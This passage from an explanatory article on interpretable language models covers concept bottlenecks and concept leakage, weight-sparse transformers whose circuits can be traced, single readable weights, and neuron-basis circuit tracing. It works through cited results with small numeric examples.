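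A matched comparison would require training the same network twice on the same data with the same compute, once with the concept module and once without. Any difference in benchmark scores would be due to the module. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs only for the small models and compared their losses, and the module's effect on performance at Steerling's size is still unknown.

### When the concept names are incomplete

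The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a model can keep its accuracy by passing along information that the concept names do not describe. Researchers call this concept leakage, which differs from label leakage, where an explanation restates its answer. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" whose score also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the prediction would be numerically correct, but it would mislead a reader about what had contributed.

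In an extreme case from image classification, a large enough set of randomly chosen words gave about the same accuracy as a set of meaningful concepts. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies with this result.

Simple algebra explains how this can happen. These classifiers represent an image as a vector *v* and each concept as a vector *t*, and the concept's score is *v* · *t*. If *v* is (3, 1) and the random words "lamp" and "Tuesday" have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), their scores are 3 and 4. The first number in *v* is the "lamp" score, and the second is the "Tuesday" score minus the "lamp" score, so the two scores contain everything in *v*. In general, if *v* has *d* numbers, the scores of *d* concepts with linearly independent vectors preserve all of it.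 The last layer can learn weights that undo the scoring and label images as accurately as it would without the concepts.

One remedy is to use fewer concepts. Jiang and colleagues suggest a number between log₂ *n* and *d*, where *n* is the number of categories. For 200 bird species, log₂ *n* is about 7.6, so eight yes-or-no concepts are enough in principle to tell them apart. One system used 10,000 concepts for this task, and another performed competitively with 32. A short list leaves less room for hidden information, but even eight concepts could serve as an arbitrary code for the species. Steerling has 33,732 named concepts for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, though it uses only the 32 highest-scoring concepts at each position.

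Developers can also give the last layer the correct concept scores during training, so that the model gains nothing by hiding information in its own scores. Madsen and colleagues did this about half the time for most of pretraining. In a small test model, this kept alignment near 3.7, compared with 2.6 when they phased out the correct scores early, and did not affect capability. They later phased out the correct scores in Steerling too, because users' texts come without them. After that, the prediction loss could again push extra information into the concept scores. Alignment would not necessarily reveal this, because it depends on which tokens a concept's vector favours, not on when the model activates the concept.

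Changing a concept and observing the result is a more direct check. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states of the pretrained model, a language model rated the concept's presence in the output at 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. The rating was 0.03 without intervention and 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt. Adding a vector therefore tends to produce the concept it is named after. But it also made the text less fluent, and the ratings would not show whether boosting "sports" had also changed the gender of the people in the text.

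Jiang and colleagues use a language model to list concepts that contradict what is known about a category, and they block positive scores for those pairs of concept and category. They report a 6% gain in accuracy and a gain of about 30% in interpretability as rated by language models. However, their system scores each concept using a text that also contains the category's name. A high score for "cardinal, red crest" may partly mean that the picture looks like a cardinal, whether or not the crest is visible. The gain in accuracy could therefore come from a new form of leakage.

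### Sparse weights

Concept bottlenecks leave the main network as it is. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network itself. In an ordinary (dense) language model, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so tracing one prediction means following an enormous number of connections. Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero:

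1. Training begins with a dense model.
2. After every update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share that it keeps shrinks as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that are enough to perform a task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Removing a unit means fixing it at its average value. Explanation quality here means how few connections are left in the circuit.

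Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuits also passed tests much like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two deletion tests for rationales. A circuit could do its task alone, and removing it made the model do badly at that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit in an early layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

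Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. A simple list with one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the model would wrongly close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model, so the circuit passed a test of simulatability for this one behaviour. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

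The researchers chose these three tasks for manual study because their circuits looked simple, so the examples are favourable cases. Each task took about a day of work. The researchers also regard circuit size as only a proxy for how well people understand a model.

### The price of sparsity

The comparison at equal loss leaves out compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model with the same loss. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, and they found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Steerling has billions.

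In models with the same total number of weights, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss, as claim (c) predicts. Larger models had a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both fell, because training could select the connections from a larger set. Capability and readability can therefore both improve as models grow, even though they conflict at any given size.

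A developer might use a sparse model only to explain a dense one, which would then lose no accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second example worked less well. With this approach, the explanation is also post hoc again and may not match the dense model's own computation.

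### Reading single weights and neurons

A circuit explains one task, and the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can cover everything a weight does. They switched off one weight at a time, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model describe what those tokens had in common. For one weight, they clustered around verbs of speech such as "shouted". Two numbers test a description:

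- recovery = share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is on only where the description applies
- inverse = share that returns when it is on only where the description does not apply

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. If the weight for verbs of speech had a recovery of 0.90 and an inverse of 0.15, it would score 0.85. To count as readable, a weight must reliably score at least 0.75 on new text, and its description may apply to at most half of all tokens.

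| Model | Nonzero weights that are readable |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture. In that comparison, sparsity made the share of readable weights about six times as large. Most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still had no reliable short description.

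Building a special design makes sense only if ordinary models are hard to read, and a recent result suggests that their neurons are a better starting point than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the model's activity as a larger set of cleaner features. Many researchers had trained these autoencoders because they thought a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

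If people can trace circuits through the neurons of ordinary models, developers have less reason to accept lower accuracy or higher costs for a model designed to be readable. But a sparse description may not be readable. A person may understand each neuron in a dense model and still be unable to follow how thousands of them combine to produce a label. In the experiments on sparse weights, the dense models had much larger circuits and almost no readable weights.
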